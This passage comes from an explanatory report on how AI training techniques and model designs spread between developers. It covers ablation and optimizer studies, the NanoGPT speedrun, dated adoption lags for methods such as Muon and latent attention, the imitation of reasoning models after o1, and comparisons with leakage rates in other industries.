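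In support of the guess, Gomez argues that Mythos handles unfamiliar problems and long chains of reasoning well but recalls facts less reliably, as one might expect from a looped model. But better reinforcement learning or more reasoning data could produce the same pattern in an ordinary Transformer. Much of the argument that Mythos uses loops comes from posts on X. The project's description goes from what Mythos is "suspected" to be to the claim that it "almost certainly" has some way of stopping its loops early, with no new evidence about Mythos in between.

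Running the code can't show whether Mythos uses loops, because the results would be the same if it didn't. One hobbyist ran the billion-parameter version on a desktop computer and confirmed that the entries of A start at exp(−1) ≈ 0.37, as the formula predicts. In smaller test models, removing the constraint on A made training stall. The hobbyist also found that the program crashes when asked for more repetitions than its configuration allows, because each repetition needs its own entry in a fixed-size table. These are useful checks on the code and on Parcae's method.

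Training OpenMythos at full scale also wouldn't show whether Mythos uses the same architecture. OpenMythos could fall short because of its data or post-training, and even if it matched Mythos, Anthropic might have reached that level with a different architecture.

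## Experiments on whether published techniques deliver

OpenMythos combines many published ideas, but Gomez has not shown that they work together in a large trained model. Anyone who builds from the literature has the same problem. Papers usually compare a new method with an older one, and the new method's inventors usually run the comparison. A developer needs to know whether the gain holds in a bigger model, with well-chosen settings and alongside other improvements.

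In 2021, Narang and colleagues at Google tested many proposed changes to the Transformer in one shared codebase and found that most made little difference. The exceptions included gated feed-forward layers, RMSNorm and mixture-of-experts layers, all of which are common in today's open-weight models.

### Removing one component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested which inventions made pretraining more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They started with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They tried at least three learning rates for each version.

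These models are very weak. A loss of 5.3 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among e⁵·³ ≈ 200 equally likely tokens.

| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position embedding instead of the 2017 encoding | 1.44× |
| Gated feed-forward layers (SwiGLU) instead of ungated ones | 1.17× |
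| RMSNorm instead of the older LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |
| AdamW instead of Adam | negligible |

Most of the changes gave less than 1.5×. Gundlach and colleagues couldn't test some important methods properly at this size, so they took estimates from other papers. These were at most 2× for mixture-of-experts layers, at most 3× for better data and 1.68× for better tokenizers.

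The gains also don't simply multiply. The team built a "retro" Transformer with an older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Based on the separate results, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably do worse there than in the Model T, which would make the modern engine look more important than it was.

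The size of this shortfall depends on how it is measured. The 1.33× gain comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while a footnote gives 2.7× for individual training runs. The gains in the table also come from individual runs, so 2.7× is probably the fairer number to compare with 3.55×. By that measure, most of the predicted gain was achieved. The shortfall is much larger when the comparison starts from the LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7×, compared with 7.9× from the fitted curves and 5.9× from individual runs.

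### Gains that grow with compute

Together, these gains are far smaller than the progress other researchers had estimated from historical models. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that pretraining efficiency improved by a total of about 22,000× from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for only about 76× in small models, even when they included the estimates for data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts layers.

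Their explanation is that a few inventions become more valuable as compute grows. To test this, they trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. They fitted each family's best results with

L − 1.9 = A / Cᵅ

where L is the loss and C is the training compute. The constant 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α is the slope of the curve on a logarithmic plot, and a larger α means that extra compute helps more. The LSTM has A = 39.7 and α = 0.067, and the retro Transformer has A = 74.9 and α = 0.089.

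Suppose a developer trains the retro Transformer with 10¹⁸ FLOP. The part of its loss above 1.9 is 74.9 / (10¹⁸)⁰·⁰⁸⁹ ≈ 1.87. To find out how much compute an LSTM needs for the same loss, one solves 39.7 / C⁰·⁰⁶⁷ = 1.87, which gives about 6.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Transformer is therefore 62 times as efficient at this scale. The same calculation gives very different answers for other budgets:

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss above 1.9 | LSTM's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Transformer's gain |
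|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.82 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14× |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.87 | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.24 | 2.8 × 10²² | 280× |
| 10²² | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,290× |

Both designs stay the same from row to row, so the gain changes only because their curves have different slopes. It grows by a factor of about 4.5 for every hundredfold increase in compute.

The other invention whose benefit depends on scale is a rule for dividing compute between parameters and text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model. The Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022 and recommended increasing parameters and text equally. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 experiments. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²²,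 and about 46 at 10²⁵, which is roughly the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4.

Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget they assume for 2023. At that scale, they credit the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer with 352×, the corrected scaling rule with 3.7×, and everything else with about 2.6×. The product is about 3,360×, a factor of 6.5 below the historical estimate. They suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or errors in their slopes could explain the gap.

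If they are right, the same public papers are worth far more to a developer with a large budget than to one with a small budget. A developer who can afford only small experiments may also miss the best ideas, because an invention that gives a 1.1× gain in a test model might give 10× at the frontier.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Epoch AI objected that the paper "involves heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so only the first row of the table above is close to the scale of anything the team trained. In a sensitivity test, the team changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress in every case.

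The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, since researchers have spent years finding good settings for Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found one large improvement by leaving out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. More tuning might narrow the gap further.

On the other hand, the paper may underestimate how many methods depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models. Their estimates of the gain differ widely (7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at only 10²⁰), but both found that it grows with compute. The gains from the small modern improvements may grow too. The modern Transformer's scaling exponent is 0.093 and the retro one's is 0.089. Gundlach and colleagues treat this difference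 as negligible, but between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP it would nearly double the modern version's advantage.

### Recipes and data from seven years

A test from September 2026 used more compute and also varied the data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections range from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier filtered for quality. Patel and Han trained models on different combinations of recipe and collection, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

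At the largest budget, the newer data gave a 12× gain and the newer recipe 3.7×. When Patel and Han changed both together, the gain was 1.57× per year, or about 15× over six years. A developer who multiplied the separate gains would expect 44×, about three times as much. Patel and Han still describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores.

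Newer methods weren't always better. The GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than the older GPT-2 recipe at 10¹⁹ FLOP, though it had done better at smaller budgets. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and code, did worse than OpenWebText. These results don't prove that the newer recipe or dataset is worse overall, because the test scores are noisy and questions in everyday English measure little of what a model knows about patents or code.

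Patel and Han also warn that better filtering may matter less in large models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text. A frontier developer that filters too strictly may run out of text and have to repeat it many times. Newer recipes may help more than the measured 3.7×, because many of their changes keep large runs stable or let them use more chips. Small models train smoothly with or without these changes, so a small experiment captures almost none of their benefit. Even the largest runs in this test used about a millionth of the compute behind DeepSeek-V4.

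### Optimizers after fair tuning

Many papers since 2023 have reported that a new optimizer trains language models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten of these optimizers against AdamW and found no speed-up above 1.4×.

Much of the difference came from badly tuned baselines. Several of the earlier papers took AdamW's settings from the published GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues found that changing only that recipe's learning rate made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double the speed without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW. Using the same settings for every optimizer isn't fair either, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW.

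To avoid this, the team tuned each optimizer separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept the new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and went through all the settings again until nothing improved. They did this for models with 130, 300 and 520 million parameters, and varied the amount of training text from one to eight times what the Chinchilla paper recommends. The full search took too much compute for models with 1.2 billion parameters, so they predicted the best settings from the smaller models. When they checked one prediction against a full search, the losses differed by less than 0.003.

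They measured speed in tokens. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens to reach the loss that another optimizer reaches with 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.3×.

| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up over AdamW | Speed-up after separate tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | about 1.3× up to 520 million parameters, 1.1× at 1.2 billion |
| Soap | 1.4× | about 1.3× up to 520 million parameters, 1.1× at 1.2 billion |
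| Mars | 2× | under 1.2× on average for optimizers of its type |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | under 1.2× on average for optimizers of its type |
| Sophia | 2× | no significant gain below 500 million parameters |

Soap's inventors had tuned AdamW separately, and their claim came closest to what Wen and colleagues found. Sophia's inventors had also tuned the learning rate, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training text, so the best rate for AdamW in their setup was unusually low.

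By 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's remaining advantage over AdamW no longer led to better test scores. After training on 193 billion tokens, the AdamW model averaged 67.15 across ten tests and the Muon model averaged 66.98. The team predicts from its fitted curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

That prediction is hard to reconcile with developers' later choices. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all used Muon for models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, presumably after running their own tests. Batch size may partly explain the discrepancy. A study by Semenov and colleagues, published at about the same time, found that two AdamW-like optimizers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think this was largely because that study's main experiments used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while theirs used at least 400,000. Muon seems to do better with larger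 batches, and DeepSeek-V4's were far larger still. Muon also needs less memory than Adam, which a comparison based on tokens doesn't capture. Adoption by three developers is probably better evidence about frontier models than an extrapolation from 1.2 billion parameters, although none of the three has published a fully tuned comparison at full scale.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that tests how far known methods can be combined. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) challenges contestants to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb text as fast as possible, using eight H100 chips. They may change almost anything except the text. They must submit enough runs to show that they didn't reach the target by luck, and each record comes with its code.

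The starting point in May 2024 was a 124-million-parameter model that took 45 minutes to train. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, according to a count by METR (2026), a group that measures AI capabilities. In June 2026 the company Recursive used an automated research system, which it describes in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), to reach 77.5 seconds, about 35 times as fast as at the start. The previous best was 79.7 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*.

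METR traces most of the progress to existing ideas. Methods taken directly from papers and software libraries gave a 6.7× speedup, adapted methods 3.0× and new inventions 1.6×, which together account for roughly the 31× achieved by March 2026. Switching to a newly released attention library set one record by cutting the time about 30%. The categories are approximate, since one person sorted the records with an AI model's help. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by one of Gundlach's team, estimates that nearly all the time saved came from using fewer arithmetic operations, with better use of the chips contributing only about 1.1×.

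The contest therefore shows that many public methods can work together in one small model, after many people spent two years finding the right combination. It also produced the Muon optimizer. But the list of records leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show how many published methods people tried without success. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* noted in 2025 that many recent improvements existed only in the contest's code, with no paper describing them. Reading the code isn't always enough either. For months, people overlooked that the software was ignoring a setting for the attention window, until an AI system found the problem.

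The evidence on larger models is encouraging but limited. In October 2024 Jordan used the methods to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that matched the largest GPT-2 model on a common-sense test. Training cost $233, compared with $576 for the baseline, which is about 2.5 times as much. At that point the small model trained three to four times as fast as its own baseline, so much of the gain carried over, though one comparison uses cost and the other time. Jordan expects some of the tricks to fail at larger scales, especially those that add restrictions to the network, such as a cap on the model's output scores. Others may be fine adjustments that suit only one size of model.

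Some of the methods also work outside the contest. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the original 45-minute version, added many of them to his nanochat project. He reported that nanochat could match GPT-2 for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most of that 600-fold saving probably didn't come from these methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, better data 8×, better learning methods 5× and more efficient software 2.5×.

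### The cost of knowing what works

These experiments suggest that a newcomer who adopted the methods in every promising paper would waste a lot of effort. Some methods do nothing once the baseline is well tuned, some help only in small models, and some overlap. The most valuable ones may look ordinary until someone runs an expensive test. The results of such tests are therefore a private asset for the developer that ran them, even if every method it uses is public.

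A rough calculation shows what the asset costs. Wen and colleagues' largest runs took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP each. At 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run like that costs about $2,000. A test with 1% of DeepSeek-V4's compute, or 10²³ FLOP, takes 70,000 chip-hours and costs about $140,000. Testing 20 methods at three learning rates each would then cost

20 × 3 × $140,000 = $8.4 million

and this covers each method only on its own. Twenty methods can be combined in more than a million ways, so researchers also need good judgement about which combinations to try. AI agents can do some of this work. Prime Intellect, a company that ran agents on a version of the speedrun, found them very good at tuning settings and combining methods, but still dependent on people for new ideas. The agents logged about 10,000 runs on a small model. A developer could not afford that many at 1% of frontier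 scale.

The main reply is that a newcomer can learn which techniques work in many cases by looking at large open-weight models. It doesn't need to test 20 optimizers, because Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu have all settled on Muon. It also doesn't need to test rotary embeddings, RMSNorm or gated feed-forward layers, which even OpenAI used in gpt-oss. Copying a whole working design is also safer than combining the best-looking parts of different papers, since gains depend on what else is in the model. This reply is strong for architecture, where copying probably removes most of the work of choosing techniques for anyone willing to stay one generation behind.

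Public models are a weaker guide to design choices on which their developers disagree. DeepSeek-V4 connects its layers with constrained hyper-connections, while Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals. Both designs evidently work in very large models, but that doesn't show which is better or how much either contributes. Some parts may remain only because nobody removed them, as the apparently redundant bias terms in gpt-oss suggest. A developer that wants to move ahead of the public models has to run its own comparisons.

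Open weights reveal much less about data and post-training, and controlled experiments in these areas are scarce. Forethought notes that there is no clean public measurement of how the gains from reinforcement learning change with compute. Small models are also poorly suited to measuring this because they solve too few of the tasks. A developer may have to train a strong model before it can find out which reinforcement-learning tasks are useful, so most newcomers cannot run the most informative experiments.

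## How individual techniques spread between developers

A developer that lacks the resources to test every new method can wait until a rival adopts one and then copy it. The technique lag is the time between a method's first use or publication and its use by another developer. Outsiders can measure this lag for published methods because papers and model files carry dates, but they can rarely do so for secret methods. The best-documented exception is the training behind OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which several rivals imitated within months although OpenAI never published the training method.

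### Dated histories

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which saves memory on long texts, with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. Moonshot used it 14 months later in Kimi K2, and Zhipu used it 21 months later in GLM-5. Developers normally settle the attention design before pretraining, so they usually can't adopt a new one until their next model. Zhipu also had to change its optimizer before latent attention performed as well as grouped-query attention.

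DeepSeek Sparse Attention spread faster. DeepSeek released it in an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, in September 2025 and published the full V3.2 report in December. Zhipu's GLM-5, which also uses it, followed two months later. Zhipu could move quickly because a developer can add it to a finished model. According to *GLM-5*, the team also tested it on a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash. Training only the new component, the indexer, lowered the score on a long-text test from 79.21 to 71.35 at 128,000 tokens. Training the whole model on another 150 billion tokens brought the score back to within 0.35 points of the original. GLM-5 itself needed only 20 billion tokens of training to adapt to the new attention.

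Zhipu seems to have copied the settings along with the method. *XM-Sparse* (2026), a paper on serving such models, lists the same limit of 2,048 selected tokens for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Zhipu's later GLM-5.3. Moonshot also chose 2,048 when it added the method to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. That number may suit all three models, or Zhipu and Moonshot may not have thought a new search worthwhile. Zhipu did make one addition in GLM-5.3, where some layers reuse the indexer's results from other layers.

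The Muon optimizer came from outside the large companies. Jordan and his collaborators first used it in the NanoGPT speedrun in October 2024 and described it in a blog post that December. In February 2025 Moonshot's researchers reported training a 16-billion-parameter model with it, after adding weight decay and rescaling the updates. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, followed in July, nine months after the first speedrun record with Muon. It needed another fix, QK-Clip, to keep its attention scores from growing too large.

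Later developers adopted both the optimizer and the fixes. *Motif 3*, a technical report from August 2026, describes using Muon with QK-Clip, 13 months after Kimi K2. The rule for QK-Clip fits on one line, but the Motif team still had to write software to run the published methods efficiently on its own cluster. To check the attention scores with little extra computation, it modified the FlashAttention-4 kernel to output each head's largest score as a by-product of the normal calculation. It also had to split Muon's calculations across chips without repeating them, and move some of the optimizer's data off the chips to save memory.

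Zhipu improved Muon by applying it to each attention head separately, starting with GLM-5 in February 2026. Kimi K3 used the method five months later and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash seven months later. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites the other two models as evidence that the method works. The paper also gives a theoretical reason for the method and cites separate research, so DeepSeek may have arrived at the idea independently. Even so, DeepSeek, which invented latent and sparse attention, was now relying on results from two companies that had copied its designs.

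DeepSeek published GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem, in February 2024. Alibaba used it for its Qwen2.5-Math models that September, but most other developers took little notice until January 2025, 11 months after publication, when DeepSeek used it to train its well-known reasoning model R1. Two of the published improvements to GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, came out within about two months of R1.

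The last case is the latent-expert design, in which experts work on compressed vectors. Nvidia described it in *LatentMoE* (2026), published in January, and had already chosen it for its Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) explains how Nvidia uses the savings. If compression shrinks the vectors from d numbers to ℓ, the model can have more experts and use more of them for each token at about the same cost:

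N′ = N · d/ℓ and K′ = K · d/ℓ

Here N is the number of experts and K is the number used per token. Kimi K3 halves the vectors, so d/ℓ is 2. By Nvidia's rule, its 896 experts with 16 in use take about the same resources to run as 448 ordinary experts with eight in use. Moonshot calls its version "Stable LatentMoE", and very likely took the idea from Nvidia, since the name and design match. *LatentMoE* appeared six months before K3. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights ten days later, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

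| Technique | First public appearance | Use by another developer | Technique lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 months |
| QK-Clip | Kimi K2, July 2025 | Motif 3, August 2026 | 13 months |
| Muon | NanoGPT speedrun, October 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 9 months |
| GRPO | DeepSeek, February 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, September 2024 | 7 months |
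| Latent experts | Nvidia, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | GLM-5, February 2026 | 5 months |
| Muon applied to each head | GLM-5, February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 months |

The median lag is seven months. The table lists early and well-documented adopters, but some smaller models adopted techniques sooner. Moonshot's 16-billion-parameter model, for example, used Muon only four months after it was used in the speedrun. The lags also include the time it takes to train and release a model. If a large pretraining run takes about three months, Moonshot had at most three months to read Nvidia's paper, test the design and commit to it.

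Some developers copy most of a design at once. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model from South Korea's national AI programme. Like DeepSeek-V3, it has 61 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers, 256 routed experts (eight used per token) and one shared expert. The main visible difference is its 64 attention heads, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 128. The team chose 64 because Moonshot had reported that extra heads brought Kimi K2 little benefit, so it did not have to repeat the experiment. It planned to train the model on 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, or 860,000 chip-hours.

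Newcomers also use older techniques. *K2-Horizon* credits the expert layers of its two largest models, released in November 2026, to a DeepSeek paper from January 2024. The lag is 34 months only because the Abu Dhabi team built these models long after the method had become standard.

### Reasoning models after o1

All the techniques in the table came with a public description. By contrast, when OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering, but didn't disclose the algorithm, the training problems, the rewards or the amount of compute. It published charts showing that scores rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer, along with a few complete examples of the model's reasoning. It hid the reasoning from users of the product.

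DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model in November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. Alibaba released one the same month, and Google followed in December. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1's weights and a detailed paper, and Moonshot announced a reasoning model called k1.5. Anthropic and xAI had released theirs by the end of February.

DeepSeek already had GRPO, but it still had to work out what to reward. Many outsiders suspected that OpenAI graded every step of the reasoning, or had the model search through a tree of possible steps. DeepSeek tried both and reported in the R1 paper that neither worked well for it, so a developer that reads the paper can skip them. Rewarding correct final answers and a simple format was enough. This raised the score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, without any worked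 examples.

With R1, developers could also spread the skill without repeating the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models, including several of Alibaba's, on 800,000 examples (about 4 billion tokens) that R1 had helped to produce. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives AIME scores of 79.8% for R1, 72.6% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way and 28.9% for one with 1.5 billion parameters. On GPQA, the test of difficult science questions, the scores are 71.5%, 62.1% and 33.8%. The 32-billion-parameter model had most of R1's ability, though less of it in science than in mathematics.

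It is tempting to conclude that imitation was cheap. Epoch AI puts R1's training at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1's at 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as much. But the figure for o1 is a guess that assumes OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. Most of the figure for R1 comes from pretraining DeepSeek-V3, which used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens:

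6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The tenfold difference is therefore mostly between the two base models. It is very weak evidence of how much compute either company needed to add reasoning.

### Why seeing a result speeds imitation

A product can help rivals even when its developer explains nothing, because they learn that the method works. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that others soon matched once someone had broken it. An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a team thinks a new training method has a 30% chance of working at all, and that if it does work, each serious attempt has a 20% chance of getting it right. After five failed attempts, the chance that the method works has dropped to

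0.3 × 0.8⁵ / (0.3 × 0.8⁵ + 0.7) ≈ 12%

The next attempt then has a 2.5% chance of success, and most managers would cancel the project. A team that has seen a rival's working version knows the method works, so its next attempt still has a 20% chance. It also knows roughly what score to aim for, which helps it tell a bug from a bad idea.

The timing of o1 fits this explanation, since the rumour about it evidently helped rivals much less than the working product did. News reports mentioned a secret OpenAI project called Q* in November 2023, when the company already had the method in some form, but no rival released a comparable model over the next ten months. After OpenAI showed o1 to the public, DeepSeek took only four months to match it on some tests.

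OpenAI's announcement of o1 clearly helped other developers, but DeepSeek released R1 only four months later, which is too soon for the announcement to explain all of the work. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, and it finished V3, a much stronger base model, that December. It might have built R1 in 2025 even if OpenAI had not announced o1. Epoch AI also reports, from word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, Anthropic probably already had most of what it needed.

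Understanding a rival's method instantly would still have limited value because, as Epoch AI points out, a developer would need to train a new model, perhaps for three months, while its rival moved on. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they still need to do research despite copying. The large companies can also learn from the small ones, particularly those that publish their weights.

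### AlphaFold 2 and a ten-point gap

Biology provides an earlier example of developers imitating a system from its announcement. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, won the CASP14 prediction contest by a wide margin at the end of 2020. DeepMind published the full method only on 15 July 2021. On the same day, a mostly academic team led from the University of Washington published its own system, RoseTTAFold.

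For those seven months, the RoseTTAFold team knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2, which compared related protein sequences, used attention, and predicted the structure directly with a component that treats rotated versions of a protein consistently. The team didn't know the exact architecture, loss functions or training methods. Epoch AI estimated from a published chart that RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

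Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and AlphaFold 2 took 3 × 10²¹. For RoseTTAFold, Epoch assumes that the team's 64 V100 chips ran without their circuits that speed up matrix arithmetic. If the chips used those circuits at the same utilization, the estimate would be about four times as high, and RoseTTAFold would have taken more compute than AlphaFold 2. So it isn't clear that more compute would have closed the gap.

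The outline of AlphaFold 2 was enough to build a good system in seven months, but not to match its accuracy. The missing details probably explain much of that gap. After DeepMind published the full method, the OpenFold project, led from Columbia University, trained its own version and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

### The spread of GPT-3

OpenAI published nearly all of GPT-3's settings, but rivals were slow to reproduce the model. In 2022 Ben Cottier studied nine language models, including GPT-3, for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He classed seven of them as similar to GPT-3 in design and at least as capable. He gathered each project's dates, compute, cost and team size from papers and interviews, and estimated some of the figures.

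DeepMind finished training a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but didn't disclose it for another year. The first successful replica was Meta's OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, also set out to reproduce GPT-3, but produced a model with 20 billion parameters instead of 175 billion.

Compute was the biggest obstacle to replicating GPT-3, followed by finding people with the right experience. Ideas and data were hardly obstacles, since the ideas were mostly public and data cost far less than compute. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on GPT-3's final training run and $49 million on compute for the whole project, while Meta spent $1.7 million and $6 million on its equivalent. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient, and from public insights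 and better open-source software. Meta's core team had 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25.

Experience and money could partly replace each other. With $10 million for compute, a developer would have room for some mistakes and would need only about four people with two years of full-time experience between them. With $2 million, it would have almost no room for failure and would need talent and hardware that only the top three to seven AI labs had at the time.

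Google and DeepMind already had enough engineers, data and chips. Cottier concludes that they mainly lacked the insight into how useful such models would be and how predictably scaling would improve them. Cottier thinks others would have needed about six months to discover this without OpenAI's papers, with a plausible range of one to 18 months. Publicity about GPT-3 was the most important accelerating factor overall, ahead of donated compute and open-source training software. The lesson is the same as with o1, except that in 2020 rivals knew the method and doubted its value.

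These are one researcher's best guesses, with wide ranges, about a handful of projects before ChatGPT. Many more companies can now afford 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute used for GPT-3, so compute no longer prevents them from copying a model of that size. It still limits who can copy current frontier models.

### Channels

Developers learn different parts of how to build a rival's model from different sources. Papers describe ideas, settings and sometimes failed experiments. They also lead people to publish related work, a process Cottier calls a "diffusion cascade". Even if a developer keeps its model secret, others release datasets, training software and smaller models until an outsider has enough to build something similar.

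Code includes details that papers omit, and seems to matter most to small teams. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had released its training code for GPT-3, EleutherAI would have saved about two months and Meta only about two weeks. Meta had engineers who could write most of the code themselves.

A model's weights reveal its architecture even when the developer hasn't described it, as happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Training on a model's outputs can transfer some of its abilities, but the outputs don't reveal the methods used to build it. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, based on Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with the model and a guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange. That would be 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to teach reasoning to its smaller models.

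Staff who change jobs can bring tacit knowledge with them, which is hard to pass on through the other channels. Epoch AI notes that researchers have moved from richer companies to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to Mistral, but that many move the other way. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, but $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Higher pay probably helps the leading companies gain more knowledge from new hires than they lose when staff leave.

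Conversation between employees of rival companies is difficult to study, and the best evidence comes from the steel industry. Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, surveyed 294 technical managers at American specialty steel firms and small steel mills. Over the period studied, 83% had given technical information to someone at another steel firm, and only 2% of those asked for such information had never provided it. In one case, a superintendent who couldn't get a new casting machine to work phoned a colleague at a direct competitor, who told him how to solve the problem.

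Steel managers traded information this way because they expected favours in return, and Schrader found that they tended to act in their employers' interests. They had less reason to share information that would improve a competitor's product than information that would only save it some money. If AI researchers behave similarly, they probably share advice on a faulty cluster much more readily than a data mixture. There is no comparable survey of AI companies, and strict confidentiality agreements may make their employees more careful than the steel managers were.

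Theft could in principle give a developer everything, including weights, code and data. Cottier left it out of a 2022 analysis because it didn't seem to have played a role in the spread of GPT-3-like models. That is weak evidence about later models, which are far more valuable. A successful thief also has good reason to hide the source, and a model built with stolen methods may look like the work of a very capable team.

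### How fast other industries leak

Economists have studied the same problem in manufacturing. For a 1985 paper, Edwin Mansfield collected data from a random sample of 100 American firms in 13 industries, all of which did a lot of research. The firms reported that their rivals learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months on average. Rivals generally had detailed information about how it worked within about a year of its development.

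A later survey in Belgium gave similar numbers. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021), in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, used answers from 423 small and medium-sized firms in Flanders about their research. About 65% reported that important research decisions had leaked to competitors, after 15 months on average. Competitors had imitated the products or processes of 46%, on average 19 months after these reached the market. Only about a fifth of the firms gave any timing, though, and firms found that question difficult even when asked for a rough estimate. Firms may also never notice some leaks, so both surveys could have missed them.

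The seven-month median for AI techniques isn't fairly comparable with Mansfield's longer times, because he asked about information that firms would rather have kept from their rivals, whereas most of the AI methods in the table came with a paper and often with code. The history of o1 is a closer comparison. Counting from November 2023, DeepSeek's R1 took 14 months, about as long as an industrial secret lasted in the 1980s. The AI industry looks faster if the count starts when a product appears, since software developers don't have to build a factory before they can copy it. R1 followed o1 by four months, while imitators of the Flemish firms needed 19.

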